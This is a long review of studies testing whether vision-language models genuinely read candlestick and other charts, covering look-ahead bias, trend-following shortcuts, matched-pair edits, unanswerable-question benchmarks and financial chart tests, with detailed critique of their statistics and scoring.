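The charts showed the stock code and the date, so a model whose training data included news about the company from the following month could answer partly from memory instead of reading the chart. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) call this parametric look-ahead bias, because information about the future is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. They developed a method that weakens the influence of remembered outcomes while a model answers. Across 11 models, it raised the correlation between rankings on years within the training data and rankings on later years from 0.78 to 0.85, so memory can change which model appears to forecast best.

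The April benchmark checked whether models were using remembered prices by comparing forecasts from two versions of GPT-4o, released in May and November 2024, for dates between the two releases. The newer version did no better, and the researchers concluded that the models had not used remembered prices. But OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-4o*, lists a single knowledge cutoff of 1 October 2023 for both versions. If that is correct, neither version had any prices from the period to remember, so the check could not have detected the problem.

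The two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, had much more opportunity to see the later prices during training. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, their training data ran to July 2025, well after the last test date.

A more direct check for memory would leave out the chart. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a test that gives the model only a company's name, its stock code and a date, and asks whether the price went up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. The model should choose "unknown" if it has no memory of the day, but will tend to pick a direction if it was trained on later news coverage.

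The models' accuracy was so close to 50 percent that memory evidently did not help them much. But Sonnet scored only about three points higher than it would have by always answering "down", and a little remembered news could account for that difference.

### QuantHarness and its pattern agent

QuantHarness, the trading system from which Antonov took the list of 16 pattern names, divides its work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. One calculates standard indicators from the prices, such as measures of momentum. A second looks for chart patterns, and a third examines the trend using two lines that software fits through recent highs and lows. A decision agent combines their reports into an order to buy or sell, and it may not abstain.

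The pattern agent receives the prices as numbers and calls a tool that draws them as a candlestick chart. It then receives the chart with a one-line description of each pattern. It must decide whether any description fits, name the pattern and justify the choice by the pattern's structure, trend and symmetry.

The main test used 100 stretches of four-hour candles for each of eight instruments. The system saw each stretch without its last three candles and had to predict the direction of those three. A buy order scored one hit for each of the three hidden closing prices above the last visible close, and a sell order scored one for each below it. If the last visible close was 100 and the next three were 101, 99 and 102, a buy order scored two hits out of three. The table gives the percentage of hits. The "slope" column comes from a rule that fits a straight line through the last 40 closing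 prices and buys if the line slopes up.

| Instrument | Random | Slope | XGBoost | QuantHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 45.0 | 46.0 | 45.3 | 50.7 |
| Crude oil futures | 41.0 | 54.3 | 40.0 | 55.0 |
| Dow Jones index | 47.0 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| S&P 500 futures | 51.0 | 43.0 | 52.0 | 55.0 |
| VIX (expected volatility) | 46.3 | 48.7 | 53.3 | 54.7 |
| Nasdaq-100 futures | 43.7 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 55.3 |
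| Nasdaq-100 fund (QQQ) | 47.3 | 56.0 | 52.7 | 59.7 |
| S&P 500 index | 47.3 | 59.7 | 60.0 | 63.7 |

QuantHarness came first on all eight instruments, which is the best evidence in its favour, but five of them follow American share indices, which move together. The published improvements also look larger than they are because the baseline is a random guesser that happened to average 46 percent instead of the expected 50. On crude oil, the reported gain of 34 percent is a rise from the guesser's 41.0 percent to 55.0 percent, which is five points better than a fair coin.

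The scores are also noisy. The three hits in a stretch are closely linked, since a price that jumps on the first candle will often stay up for the next two. If prices moved at random, a guesser's score over 100 stretches would typically differ from 50 percent by about four points (one standard error). Only the scores for the Nasdaq-100 fund and the S&P 500 index differ by more than twice that. Share prices rose over much of the decade those two samples cover, so a system that always bought might also have scored above 50 percent, but the comparison does not include one.

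The slope rule's score depended heavily on the sample. It scored 43.0 percent in one S&P 500 row and 59.7 percent in the other, although both rows track the same 500 companies. The futures data start in 2022 and the index data in 2015.

The write-up also reports an accuracy of 80 percent from a much smaller test. The researchers took one stretch of 100 candles from the S&P 500 index and made ten forecasts from overlapping windows, each starting five candles after the last. Eight were right. The overlap means the forecasts were not independent, but even if they had been, the 95 percent confidence interval for the accuracy would run from 49 to 94 percent by the Wilson formula.

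None of these figures measures the pattern agent on its own. The current write-up doesn't report any test of the system with that agent switched off, or compare the patterns the agent names with labels from another source. The evidence for the agent's chart reading consists of worked examples, such as a descending triangle in crude oil with falling highs above a floor near 78. The decision agent is also instructed to follow the slope of the main trendline when the picture is unclear, so it can forecast correctly even when the pattern report is useless.

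### How to score 77 percent without looking

Chen (2025), in *Comparing Vision-Instruct LLMs, Vision-Based Deep Learning, and Numeric Models*, reports accuracies that look far better. Chen trained two 2024 VLMs, Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) and Qwen2-VL (7 billion), on 20-day candlestick charts of Apple, Tencent and Toyota. The models predicted whether the price would rise or fall over the next five days and were right 70 to 87 percent of the time. The highest scores came after Chen also adjusted the models' stated probabilities.

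The results for a support vector machine in the same comparison, which worked from numbers, explain much of this. On Apple stock, it caught every rise, and 77 percent of its "up" forecasts were right, as were 77 percent of its forecasts overall. It must therefore have answered "up" virtually every time, which was enough to score 77 percent. Without the adjustment, Qwen scored 72 percent on Apple and Llama 79 percent.

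A share that rose in 77 percent of all five-day periods would be extraordinary. The prompt refers to movement "within the next five days", so a share may have been labelled as rising if it closed above its starting price on any of those days. In a simple random walk, the chance of at least one such close in five days is about 75 percent, which is close to the figures for all three companies.

The way Chen divided the data may also be a problem. Chen used 80 percent of the images for training and 20 percent for validation, but does not say that the split was by date. Charts that start one day apart share 19 of their 20 days and most of the period to be predicted. If the split was random, the models had already trained on near-copies of the validation charts, labeled with their outcomes.

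### A forecast is weak evidence about what a model saw

Some researchers treat a forecast as evidence that the model recognised a pattern. *VISTA* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a share with ten daily prices of 100, 102, 101, 100, 101, 102, 101, 100, 101 and 100. A model given only the numbers forecast 102 and 101. When it was also given a line chart, it forecast 101 and 100. The researchers take the lower forecast to mean that the model had recognised a descending triangle with a ceiling at 101 that the price never rose above. But the price was above 101 on two of the ten days, so either the model misread the chart or the researchers inferred too much from two forecast prices.

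The study's main experiment asked models to predict the next five share prices of four French companies from 100 days of prices. Five small VLMs received the prices as both numbers and a chart, while text-only models received just the numbers. The models with charts had smaller squared errors in all but one comparison, by as much as 90 percent. Most comparisons were between different models, which makes the effect of the chart hard to separate from other differences. Only Gemma 3 was tested both with and without the chart, and its error was between 9 and 59 percent lower with it. The chart may have helped, but a smaller error could also mean that the model stayed closer to the last price, which is usually a good guess over five days. The study did not compare the models' predictions with simply repeating that price.

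The published version of this work adds 15 short, made-up price series, each drawn to match a textbook pattern. It scores forecasts against the move the pattern is supposed to predict, not against real market outcomes. GPT-4V, given both a chart and the numbers, matched 13 of the 15, and GPT-4o, given only the numbers, matched six. The scoring is doubtful. One series, a "cup and handle", ends at 101 and should lead to a rise. GPT-4o forecast 103 and 105, while GPT-4V forecast 99.3 and 99.4, but the published table lists GPT-4V as the winner.

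Even when forecasts are carefully scored against real prices, they can come true whether or not the pattern is on the chart. A model that misreads a chart can still correctly predict a rally if a takeover bid arrives the next day, and bad earnings can make a forecast wrong even though it was based on a real double bottom. The effects of these events average out over many charts, but the average score still depends on how well the patterns predict prices as well as on how well the model reads them. If the patterns predict nothing, a model that reads charts perfectly will score 50 percent, the same as one that can't read them at all.

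The test would be weak even if the patterns worked. If prices moved in the direction a pattern implies 55 percent of the time, a generous assumption, a model that read every chart perfectly and followed the patterns would score 55 percent. A model that misread half the charts, and in effect guessed on those, would score 52.5 percent. A test would need around 3,000 charts with independent outcomes to have a four-in-five chance of telling the two models apart. The April benchmark has more forecasts than that, but they come from about 16 dates, so their outcomes are not all independent.

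A model can score better than a coin flip by following the slope, remembering old news or always answering "up". More data would narrow the margin of error but would not show how the model got its score. Wang formally proves that such scores cannot establish that an answer is grounded, meaning that it changes when the relevant part of the chart changes.

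## Tests that change the chart's evidence and keep its trend

Breakouts show why forecast scores like those in the April benchmark, *Do VLMs Truly "Read" Candlesticks?* (2026), cannot distinguish a model that reads a chart's details from one that follows its slope. A share breaks out when it closes above its recent trading range, and many chartists then expect further gains, especially if volume is high. But a share usually reaches the top of its range by rising, so breakouts tend to follow a climb. A model that extends the slope will therefore answer "up" on nearly the same charts as a model that recognises the breakout.

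A researcher can separate the effect of a breakout from that of the earlier trend by editing the breakout and leaving the trend alone. Wang did this in Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval, a single-author preprint from June 2026. (A martingale is a process whose past doesn't help predict whether it will rise or fall next.) The seven models tested leaned towards the direction the price had already taken. They also did not respond to the edited signals in the way charting rules imply, but that result is harder to interpret because one of the main rules is disputed.

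### What an audit of ordinary charts can miss

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. A model uses a *trend shortcut* when it answers from a chart's overall slope instead of the relevant detail. Wang proves a limit on how well anyone can detect this shortcut from ordinary charts.

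Suppose one model answers "70 percent up" if a chart ends in a breakout and "30 percent up" if it doesn't. Another model gives the same two answers based only on whether the slope is steep. On 99 percent of charts, the breakout and the steep slope are either both present or both absent. An auditor shows 50 charts to one of the models and has to work out which model it is.

The chance that none of the 50 charts separates the two cues is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. In that case both models would give the same 50 answers, and the auditor can only guess. The auditor will therefore be wrong about 30 percent of the time. Wang's theorem uses a simpler and slightly weaker bound, which holds for every possible way of scoring the answers:

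error ≥ ½ · (1 − m · ε)

Here m is the number of charts and ε is the share of charts on which the cues lead to different answers. With 50 charts and an ε of 1 percent, the auditor is wrong at least a quarter of the time about whichever model is harder to identify.

The bound drops to zero at 100 charts, so the theorem does not rule out learning from a larger collection. With 300 charts, the chance that none separates the cues is only 5 percent. Wang concludes that no score from ordinary charts can certify that a model uses the evidence. This goes further than the proof, which requires the cues to coincide almost always, and the preprint does not estimate how often they differ in real markets. An auditor who knew which charts separated the cues could also score those charts separately, instead of combining them with the rest in a single accuracy figure.

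### Matched pairs

Researchers can create such charts by editing instead of waiting for them to occur. A *matched pair* consists of two charts that are identical except for one deliberate change. Wang edits the prices and volumes before drawing the chart, so the image has no blur or grey patch that would reveal the change. One edit turns a confirmed breakout into a failed one by lowering the last closing price to below the top of the range and shrinking the last volume bar. The older candles, colours and layout stay the same. Because the edit keeps the trend, we would expect a model to change its answer only if it reads the breakout.

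Models' answers vary a little at random, so one pair is not enough. Suppose a grounded model moves its probability in the right direction on 70 percent of pairs, and a slope-follower does so on 50 percent, by luck. The margin, δ, is 0.2. If the auditor calls a model grounded when it gets at least 60 percent of the pairs right, the chance of a mistake with n pairs is at most

exp(−n · δ² / 2)

For 351 pairs, the number Wang scored for most models, this is exp(−7.02), or less than 0.1 percent. Part of the advantage over the audit of 50 charts comes from using seven times as many items. With 50 pairs, the auditor would be wrong up to about 10 percent of the time, still much better than 30 percent.

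In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had experts make small edits to test questions, usually changing the right answer. Models did worse on the edited questions, by up to 25 percent on some tests. They warn that such edits can show that a model fails but not that it is competent, because nobody can try every possible edit. A model that passed Wang's pairs might still fail on a signal those pairs don't include.

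The guarantee also assumes that both charts in a pair have the same trend. This assumption is questionable when the edit moves the last closing price, because the last candle is part of the slope that a viewer sees. If one chart ends higher than the other, a model could respond to the extra rise without recognising a breakout.

### Four sets of charts

The charts start from real price histories of shares, funds and cryptocurrencies. In the main setting, each chart shows 60 candles and the outcome concerns the next five. Wang removed names, dates and actual prices, and rescaled every chart so that the first closing price is 100, so a model can't use memorised information about a company. The colours, backgrounds and volume panels vary. The benchmark sets the outcomes by rule instead of using the real later prices, and the rules differ across the four sets of charts.

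In the first set of tests, the outcome is unrelated to the chart. One version scores every chart twice, once as if the price had risen and once as if it had fallen. Another simulates future prices with changing volatility but no tendency to rise or fall. A third balances the outcomes so that each kind of trend, such as a steep climb, is followed by a rise half the time and a fall half the time. The best possible response is to answer 50 percent or abstain.

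The second set contains the matched pairs, which cover breakouts on high volume, failed breakouts, reversals marked by a long wick, quiet spells that end in a burst of movement, and conflicting signals. A grounded model should assign a higher probability to a price rise when the edit adds a bullish signal and a lower one when it adds a bearish signal.

The third set varies the relation between trend and outcome. In the first part the price tends to continue in its past direction, in the second the past direction doesn't predict the outcome, and in the last the price tends to reverse. A model that follows the trend will look skilful in the first part and do worse than chance in the last.

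The fourth set puts the same local signal into a trending, sideways or turbulent market. A model should abstain more often in turbulent markets, but Wang reports results on this set only for simple programs, such as a collection of charting rules that got 63 percent right. The preprint therefore provides no evidence on whether VLMs adjust their confidence to the state of the market.

Each model received 800 charts from each of the first two sets and 400 from each of the others. It received some charts several times, with different prompts or in different styles. None of the prompts included a request for step-by-step reasoning.

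### Turning answers into coefficients

To separate the influence of the trend from that of the signal, Wang fits one equation to each model's answers on the first two sets:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β_S · S + β_E · E + prompt effect + style effect + noise

p is the stated probability of a rise. The left side is its log-odds, which is 0 at 50 percent and grows without limit as p approaches 100 percent. The constant α represents a general lean towards "up" or "down". S is the past trend, measured in standard deviations from the average chart. E is +1 for a bullish signal, −1 for a bearish one and 0 if the benchmark added no signal.

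The trend coefficient, β_S, measures how far the past trend moves the answer. With a coefficient of 0.41, a chart one standard deviation steeper than average raises an answer of 50 percent to 60 percent. The evidence coefficient, β_E, should be positive if a model follows the charting rules. The equation assumes that every signal has the same effect whatever the trend, so a model that read one kind of signal correctly and another backwards could have a β_E near zero.

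The other main measures do not depend on the equation. *Null overconfidence* is the average distance between the stated probability and 50 percent on the unpredictable charts. Wang converts it into a penalty using the squared-error score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a rise, 0 for a fall). A forecast of "72 percent up" scores 0.28², or 0.078, if the price rises, and 0.72², or 0.518, if it falls. On an unpredictable chart the average is 0.298. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25, so the unjustified confidence adds 0.048. For a stated probability p, the added penalty is (p − ½)², which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the model is certain every time.

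*Trend bias* compares the average probability on the fifth of charts with the strongest past rises to the average on the fifth with the strongest past falls. On unpredictable charts, the two averages should be equal.

The *swap gap* is calculated from the third set. It is the model's AUC when prices continue their trend minus its AUC when they reverse it. A model with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.25, for example, has a gap of 0.5. AUC, a standard measure, is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen chart whose price rises than to one whose price falls, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

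### The models follow the trend

The test covered four commercial models (GPT-5.3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and an unspecified version of Claude Sonnet) and three small models whose weights anyone can download. GPT-5.3 already had a successor when the preprint appeared.

| Model | Null overconfidence (points) | Trend bias (points) | Trend coefficient | Swap gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 10.1 | 13.3 | 0.200 | 0.503 |
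| GPT-4.1 | 10.3 | 17.4 | 0.268 | 0.455 |
| Claude Sonnet | 16.1 | 16.6 | 0.372 | 0.448 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8 | 14.5 | 0.216 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.4 | 32.2 | 0.409 | 0.520 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.6 | 11.3 | 0.208 | 0.399 |
| InternVL3-8B | 19.2 | 30.0 | 0.365 | 0.591 |

Every trend coefficient is more than eight times its standard error, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen was the most overconfident. Its answers on unpredictable charts were on average 22 points away from 50 percent, about as far off as the "72 percent" answer above. The models followed the trend only partly. A simple program that predicts that the trend of the last 20 candles will continue has a trend bias of 72 points, more than twice that of any VLM.

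The models could not know that the outcomes were random. They saw realistic price charts, and many traders believe that trends persist, so some lean towards the trend may reflect a belief about markets rather than a misreading. Such a belief would have to be very strong to support Qwen's difference of 32 percentage points over five candles, and that is hard to justify. *Retail Trader's Ruin* (Darmanin, 2026) tested a popular trend rule on about four decades of Nasdaq-100 prices, and the result was too imprecise to show whether the rule had any edge.

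The prompt mattered even more for two of the open models. Its largest effect was 0.92 for Qwen and 1.07 for InternVL, enough to raise a 50 percent answer to 71 and 74 percent, respectively. For the commercial models, the largest effect was below 0.19. Some prompts went beyond rewording by stressing risk or encouraging abstention, but none changed the chart.

Colour had no measurable effect. When Wang swapped red and green, the average answer moved by at most half a percentage point. This is consistent with a model that responds to the shape of the price path rather than one that reads green as good.

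### The models do not follow the signals

The next table covers the edited charts. *Signal recovery* is the AUC for telling bullish signals from bearish ones across all the charts. The *pair score* is the share of matched pairs on which the answer moved in the direction the rule implies, counting identical answers as half. Chance is 0.5 for both.

| Model | Evidence coefficient (standard error) | Signal recovery | Pair score | Cited-evidence score |
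|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | −0.077 (0.028) | 0.512 | 0.430 | −0.003 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.077 (0.030) | 0.517 | 0.466 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet | −0.171 (0.046) | 0.488 | 0.444 | 0.014 |
| GPT-4o | −0.064 (0.028) | 0.486 | 0.453 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.008 (0.034) | 0.486 | 0.504 | −0.018 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −0.020 (0.015) | 0.469 | 0.507 | −0.004 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.042 (0.027) | 0.478 | 0.499 | −0.003 |

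The open and commercial models scored similarly but failed in different ways. The open models gave exactly the same probability for both charts in 86 to 96 percent of pairs. The commercial models did so in only 15 to 67 percent, but when their answers changed, they moved in the direction the rule implies only 36 to 46 percent of the time.

The effects are small. Claude has the most negative coefficient, which means that a bullish signal lowers a 50 percent answer to about 46 percent. The same signal lowers the answer to 48 percent for GPT-5.3 and GPT-4.1. A model may also detect an edit and still give an identical answer, because models tend to state round numbers and the edit might shift the underlying estimate by too little to turn "65 percent" into "70 percent".

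The *cited-evidence score* tests whether the parts of a chart that a model cites as evidence affect its answer. Wang edits the cited part and, separately, an irrelevant part by a similar amount, then compares how far each edit moves the probability. Claude's score of 0.014, which no other model exceeded, means that editing the cited part moved the probability 1.4 percentage points further than editing the irrelevant part.

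Wang treats the three open models' scores as measured zeros, because with 2,000 edits the test could detect a difference of about 0.4 points. Qwen's score is well below zero by that standard, meaning that editing the parts it cited changed its answer less than editing parts it had not mentioned. The commercial models had only 300 edits each, so the test would probably have missed an effect smaller than about one point. A low score also means less for a model that rarely responds to any edit, since its answer barely changes whether the edited parts were cited or not.

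### Misreading the chart or rejecting the rule

Much of the negative result comes from one family of signals, the failed breakout on low volume, in which the last price move is upward but few shares changed hands. The charting rule treats this as bearish because a rise without volume supposedly lacks support. The models' answers followed the upward move, and their pair score on this family was 0.12. Wang concludes that the models track the surface direction of the price instead of the meaning of the signal.

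But a model could detect both the rise and the low volume and still predict further gains, because it does not treat the rule as reliable. The task was to estimate the probability that the price would rise, so a forecaster who thinks the rule is wrong should not follow it.

Evidence on the rule is mixed. In support of it, Stickel and Verrecchia (1994), in *Evidence that Trading Volume Sustains Stock Price Changes*, found that large price moves on weak volume tended to reverse at least partly the next day, while those on strong volume did not. Bulkowski, in *Bulkowski on Volume*, looked at more than 8,000 breakouts from rectangles and from double and triple tops and bottoms between 1991 and 2011. The price failed to rise more than 10 percent after 14 percent of upward breakouts on above-average volume, but after only 5 percent of those on below-average volume, the opposite of what the rule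 would suggest. The two findings may be compatible, since one concerns the next day and the other the whole move that followed. They show that there can be reasons for a model not to treat low volume as a warning.

A similar doubt applies to the open models that ignored the signals. Darmanin measured returns after seven candlestick patterns in more than 4,000 American stocks. The largest effect was 0.026 standard deviations. If returns were roughly bell-shaped, a shift of that size would raise the chance of an above-average return from 50 to about 51 percent. A forecaster who knew this would barely change the answer when such a pattern appeared. (The seven patterns did not include breakouts, so the result does not settle the volume rule.)

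Wang's definition of chart understanding requires a model to follow the charting rules whether or not the rules work. This is reasonable if the prompt states the rule. Some prompts included a "rule card", but the preprint pools their results with the rest. If separate results showed that the models' answers still moved the wrong way when the prompt gave the rule, misreading would be the more likely explanation.

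The models also listed the signals they saw. A model that listed "breakout on low volume" and then answered "70 percent up" would have read the chart correctly but rejected the rule. The preprint does not report how accurate these lists were, so it does not show how often the models named a signal that was absent. That figure would have been the test's closest measure of hallucinated patterns.

Wang's proof uses a looser standard for grounding than the results section. It counts a model as grounded if its answer always moves in the same direction when the evidence changes and the trend does not, even if that direction goes against the rule. By that standard, the commercial models' answers are at least partly grounded, because they respond to the edit more often than the open models' answers do.

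The score of 0.12 also implies that the commercial models did better on other signals. It is unlikely to be an average over all seven models, because the open models' identical answers earn half a point each and would raise it. The commercial models' overall pair scores are around 0.45. If 0.12 is their score on failed breakouts, and failed breakouts make up half the pairs, their scores on the remaining signals must average nearly 0.8. If failed breakouts make up a third, that average is about 0.6. Wang calls this family dominant but doesn't report its share of the pairs or the scores for the others. The near-chance totals may therefore result from the models going against one rule and partly following several others.

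### When the scores fall to 0.3

Edited charts can look artificial. A program given summary statistics of the price windows could distinguish the edited set from the unpredictable set with an AUC of 0.93, so a VLM might be reacting to traces of the editing rather than the signal. Wang checked this by giving more weight to pairs whose background resembled unedited charts.

The pair scores hardly changed. GPT-5.3's moved most, from 0.430 to 0.405. Signal recovery fell from about 0.5 to between 0.31 and 0.34 for every model, and all seven 95 percent intervals lie entirely below 0.5. Recovery is therefore well below chance, although Wang describes it as still weak and the finding as stable. Reversing the models' answers on these charts would give a score of about 0.7.

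The open models gave identical answers on nearly all pairs, yet their recovery scores fell as far as the commercial models' did, so responses to the edits cannot explain the drop. Unlike the pair score, signal recovery compares charts with different trends. In the reweighted sample, bearish signals may appear mostly on rising charts and bullish ones on falling charts, and a model that follows the trend would then rank them backwards. A pure trend rule already scores 0.463 before reweighting, which hints at this explanation. The rule's score after reweighting would test it, but the preprint does not include that score.

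The pair score is therefore the better evidence of whether models respond to signals, and it held up under the check. But the reweighting corrects only for the features that Wang recorded, so other traces of editing may remain.

### Models trained to pass

If no model could pass the test, the edits might be too small to see, so Wang trained three control models on the benchmark's rules.

| Control model | Pair score | Signal recovery | Trend bias (points) | Swap gap | Cited-evidence score |
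|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.675 | 0.662 | 5.7 | 0.111 | −0.009 |
| Full | 0.909 | 0.963 | 11.4 | −0.465 | 0.207 |
| Full, calibrated | 0.832 | 0.952 | 1.2 | −0.019 | 0.097 |

The full model moved the right way on 91 percent of the pairs, so the signals are visible in the images and a VLM can learn to use them. Poor image quality is therefore unlikely to explain the other models' errors. The 91 percent result does not show that a good chart reader would score as high without training, because the control models learned the rules that the benchmark scores, including the disputed one about volume, while the seven other models had to infer which rules applied.

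The full model also learned a new shortcut, which was to predict that the trend would reverse. Its swap gap of −0.465 means that it did better when prices reversed their trend than when they continued it. Wang attributes this to aggressive training on the signals. The choice of signals may also have contributed, because the most common one pairs an upward move with a bearish label, and a model can get many of those right by treating any rise as bearish.

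Training on edited examples has caused problems in other fields too. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows that, for text, a model trained this way learns the right decision rule if the edits cover every relevant feature, but can learn the wrong one if people change only a few. The calibrated control largely avoided the problem, with a swap gap close to zero, but its pair score was lower.

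### The same models on ordinary charts

The open models' lack of response does not extend to charts in general. *Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 440 questions about bar charts, line charts, maps and other graphics. A VLM rebuilt each chart as data and drawing code, and people checked the difficult cases. Software then changed the data, drew ten new versions and computed the new answers. The test, from May 2026, covered 15 models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and all three of Wang's open models.

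The table covers questions that a model had answered correctly on the original chart. It shows the percentage of altered charts on which the model gave the new correct answer, repeated its old answer, or gave a different wrong one. The three collections are ordered roughly from easy to hard.

| Charts and models | Correct | Old answer repeated | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, commercial | 92.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
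| ChartQA, open | 85.1 | 2.3 | 12.5 |
| CharXiv, commercial | 72.6 | 6.0 | 21.4 |
| CharXiv, open | 47.3 | 14.9 | 37.8 |
| ChartMuseum, commercial | 57.9 | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| ChartMuseum, open | 41.0 | 15.8 | 43.2 |

Even the open models wrongly repeated their old answer on at most 16 percent of the altered charts. They usually responded to the change, and their more common error was to replace the old answer with another incorrect one. On ChartMuseum, the models did best when text on the chart gave the answer and worse when they had to compare shapes or lengths, which is mostly what price charts require.

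Differences between the tests could explain the open models' very different results. Jiang and colleagues changed data throughout the chart and asked for a definite fact, such as the longest bar. Wang changed only the last few candles and asked for a probability. A model can easily give the same probability for two slightly different charts, but the correct answer to a question about the longest bar changes when another bar becomes the longest.

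Repeated answers could come from memory, since some of the original charts were public and may have been in the models' training data. They could also come from what similar charts usually show. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) edited images to contradict a familiar expectation, and many models' errors matched the expectation instead of the image. A chart with most of a familiar price pattern could in principle lead to the same mistake, but neither study tested that.

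Wang's main signals did not include double bottoms or head-and-shoulders patterns either. Matched pairs of charts would suit both. A researcher could take a double bottom with troughs at 100 and 102, raise the second trough to 110, and then return the price to its original path, so that the chart's start, end and overall slope stayed the same. The researcher would ask the model whether each chart contains a double bottom, not whether the price will rise. A model that answered "yes" to both would have reported a pattern that was not in the altered chart, and a disagreement about charting rules could not explain the error.

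## Tests with unanswerable questions and degraded charts

If a chart has no head-and-shoulders pattern, the only good answer to "Where is the head-and-shoulders?" is that it isn't there. Researchers have tested models on hundreds of similarly unanswerable questions about charts in general. The correct answers are harder to dispute than those for price patterns, because nobody can reasonably disagree about whether a chart includes a bar for 2019. In the main test, from September 2025, most models failed most of the unanswerable questions, and some of the models that did worst on them were among the best at answering ordinary questions.

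### Questions with nothing to find

In *ChartHal*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 1,062 questions about charts from scientific papers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the questions and reference answers, and human annotators removed the unsuitable ones and corrected the rest. Only 239 of the questions have an answer in the chart.

The other 823 are of three kinds. To see how they differ, imagine a line chart of a company's share price that rises steadily from 80 in January to 120 in June. (The chart and the questions below are invented, but they follow the instructions that o4-mini received.)

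- **Unrelated** (269 questions): "What share of the country's electricity came from wind?" The chart has nothing to do with electricity.
- **Absent** (344 questions): "What was the share price in September?" The topic is right, but the chart ends in June.
- **Contradicted** (210 questions): "The price fell between January and June. What was it at the end of June?" The chart gives the price, 120, but the opening statement is false.

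The question "Where is the head-and-shoulders?" is closest to the absent kind. It becomes a contradicted question if the user first states that the pattern is there and then asks for the price at its neckline. Pattern questions are probably harder than most in ChartHal, because a model has to find and compare the peaks to tell that a head-and-shoulders is missing, whereas it can tell that September is missing by reading the axis labels.

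Each model received only the chart and the question, with no hint that the question might be unanswerable. GPT-4o graded the responses. The table shows the percentage it marked correct.

| Model | Answerable | Unrelated | Absent | Contradicted | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 79.9 | 8.2 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 70.7 | 20.8 | 29.1 | 19.5 | 34.5 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 65.3 | 10.8 | 14.5 | 3.3 | 22.8 |
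| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.6 | 36.8 | 52.6 | 49.5 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 54.0 | 27.9 | 36.9 | 6.7 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.6 | 65.1 | 69.8 | 19.0 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.3 | 25.7 | 25.3 | 1.9 | 25.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 41.8 | 13.8 | 26.5 | 0.0 | 21.5 |

The totals in the last column depend heavily on the mix of questions. A program that always replied "The chart does not show this" would be right on all the unrelated and absent questions, which make up 613 of the 1,062. Its score of 58 percent would be higher than that of every model in the test.

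GPT-5-mini did best on the answerable questions but failed 84 percent of the absent ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did much worse on the answerable questions but recognised most of the absent ones. A model does not have to give up one ability to gain the other, since the 72B model also beat all three smaller Qwen models on the answerable questions. More reasoning raised GPT-5's total only from 34.4 to 34.5 percent. Six of the nine open models got every contradicted question wrong.

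### Failures that are not inventions

Some of these failures are sensible general answers to questions unrelated to the chart. They score zero, although they have little to do with inventing data and a user might be happy with them. This scoring may be why GPT-5 did worse on unrelated questions than on questions about information absent from the chart, even though an unrelated topic should be easier to spot.

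The contradicted questions have a similar problem. In the example above, "120" is a correct reading of the chart, but the grader gives no credit unless the model also points out that the price did not fall. The scores near zero therefore show that models rarely object to a false statement, but do not measure how often the models then misread the chart.

The scores on answerable questions also need careful interpretation, because the grader checks the 75 open-ended ones for plausible reasoning and a suitably cautious tone, not for a correct fact. The absent questions, whose answers are not in the chart, are the best guide to hallucinated patterns, because a response that does not mention the missing information is usually made up.

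GPT-4o may also have made grading mistakes. In *BEAR-Bench* (Chubarova, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2026), a test on business and scientific documents, people agreed with 198 of GPT-4o's 200 verdicts, but there it only had to compare each response with a reference answer. Judging whether a response has properly challenged a false premise is less clear-cut.

### Real company charts

*FinChart-Bench* (Shu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on charts from company presentations. The benchmark has 1,200 charts from 2015 to 2024 and 7,016 questions, all of which have an answer. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, and the researchers checked each one. Random guessing would score about 50 percent on the true/false questions and 25 percent on the multiple-choice ones.

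| Model | True/false | Multiple choice | Numerical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.9 | 91.7 | 63.6 |
| o3 | 97.9 | 92.2 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3 | 89.7 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.2 | 83.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.9 | 77.6 | 57.6 |
| Mistral 3.1 (24B) | 93.0 | 84.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.1 | 82.8 | 37.3 |

On the numerical questions, the leading models did worst on line, bar and area charts without printed values, and much better when the chart gave the number next to each point or bar. Shu and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble matching a point on a line to its value on the axis. This matters for price charts, which rarely print a value beside each candle. If a double bottom has troughs at 100 and 102, a model that reads the second trough as 104 will wrongly reject the pattern under Lo and colleagues' rule.

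The grading required an exact match, so the scores do not measure how large the errors were. On a chart without printed values, the reference answer may itself be an estimate.

### Judging a claim and accepting a premise

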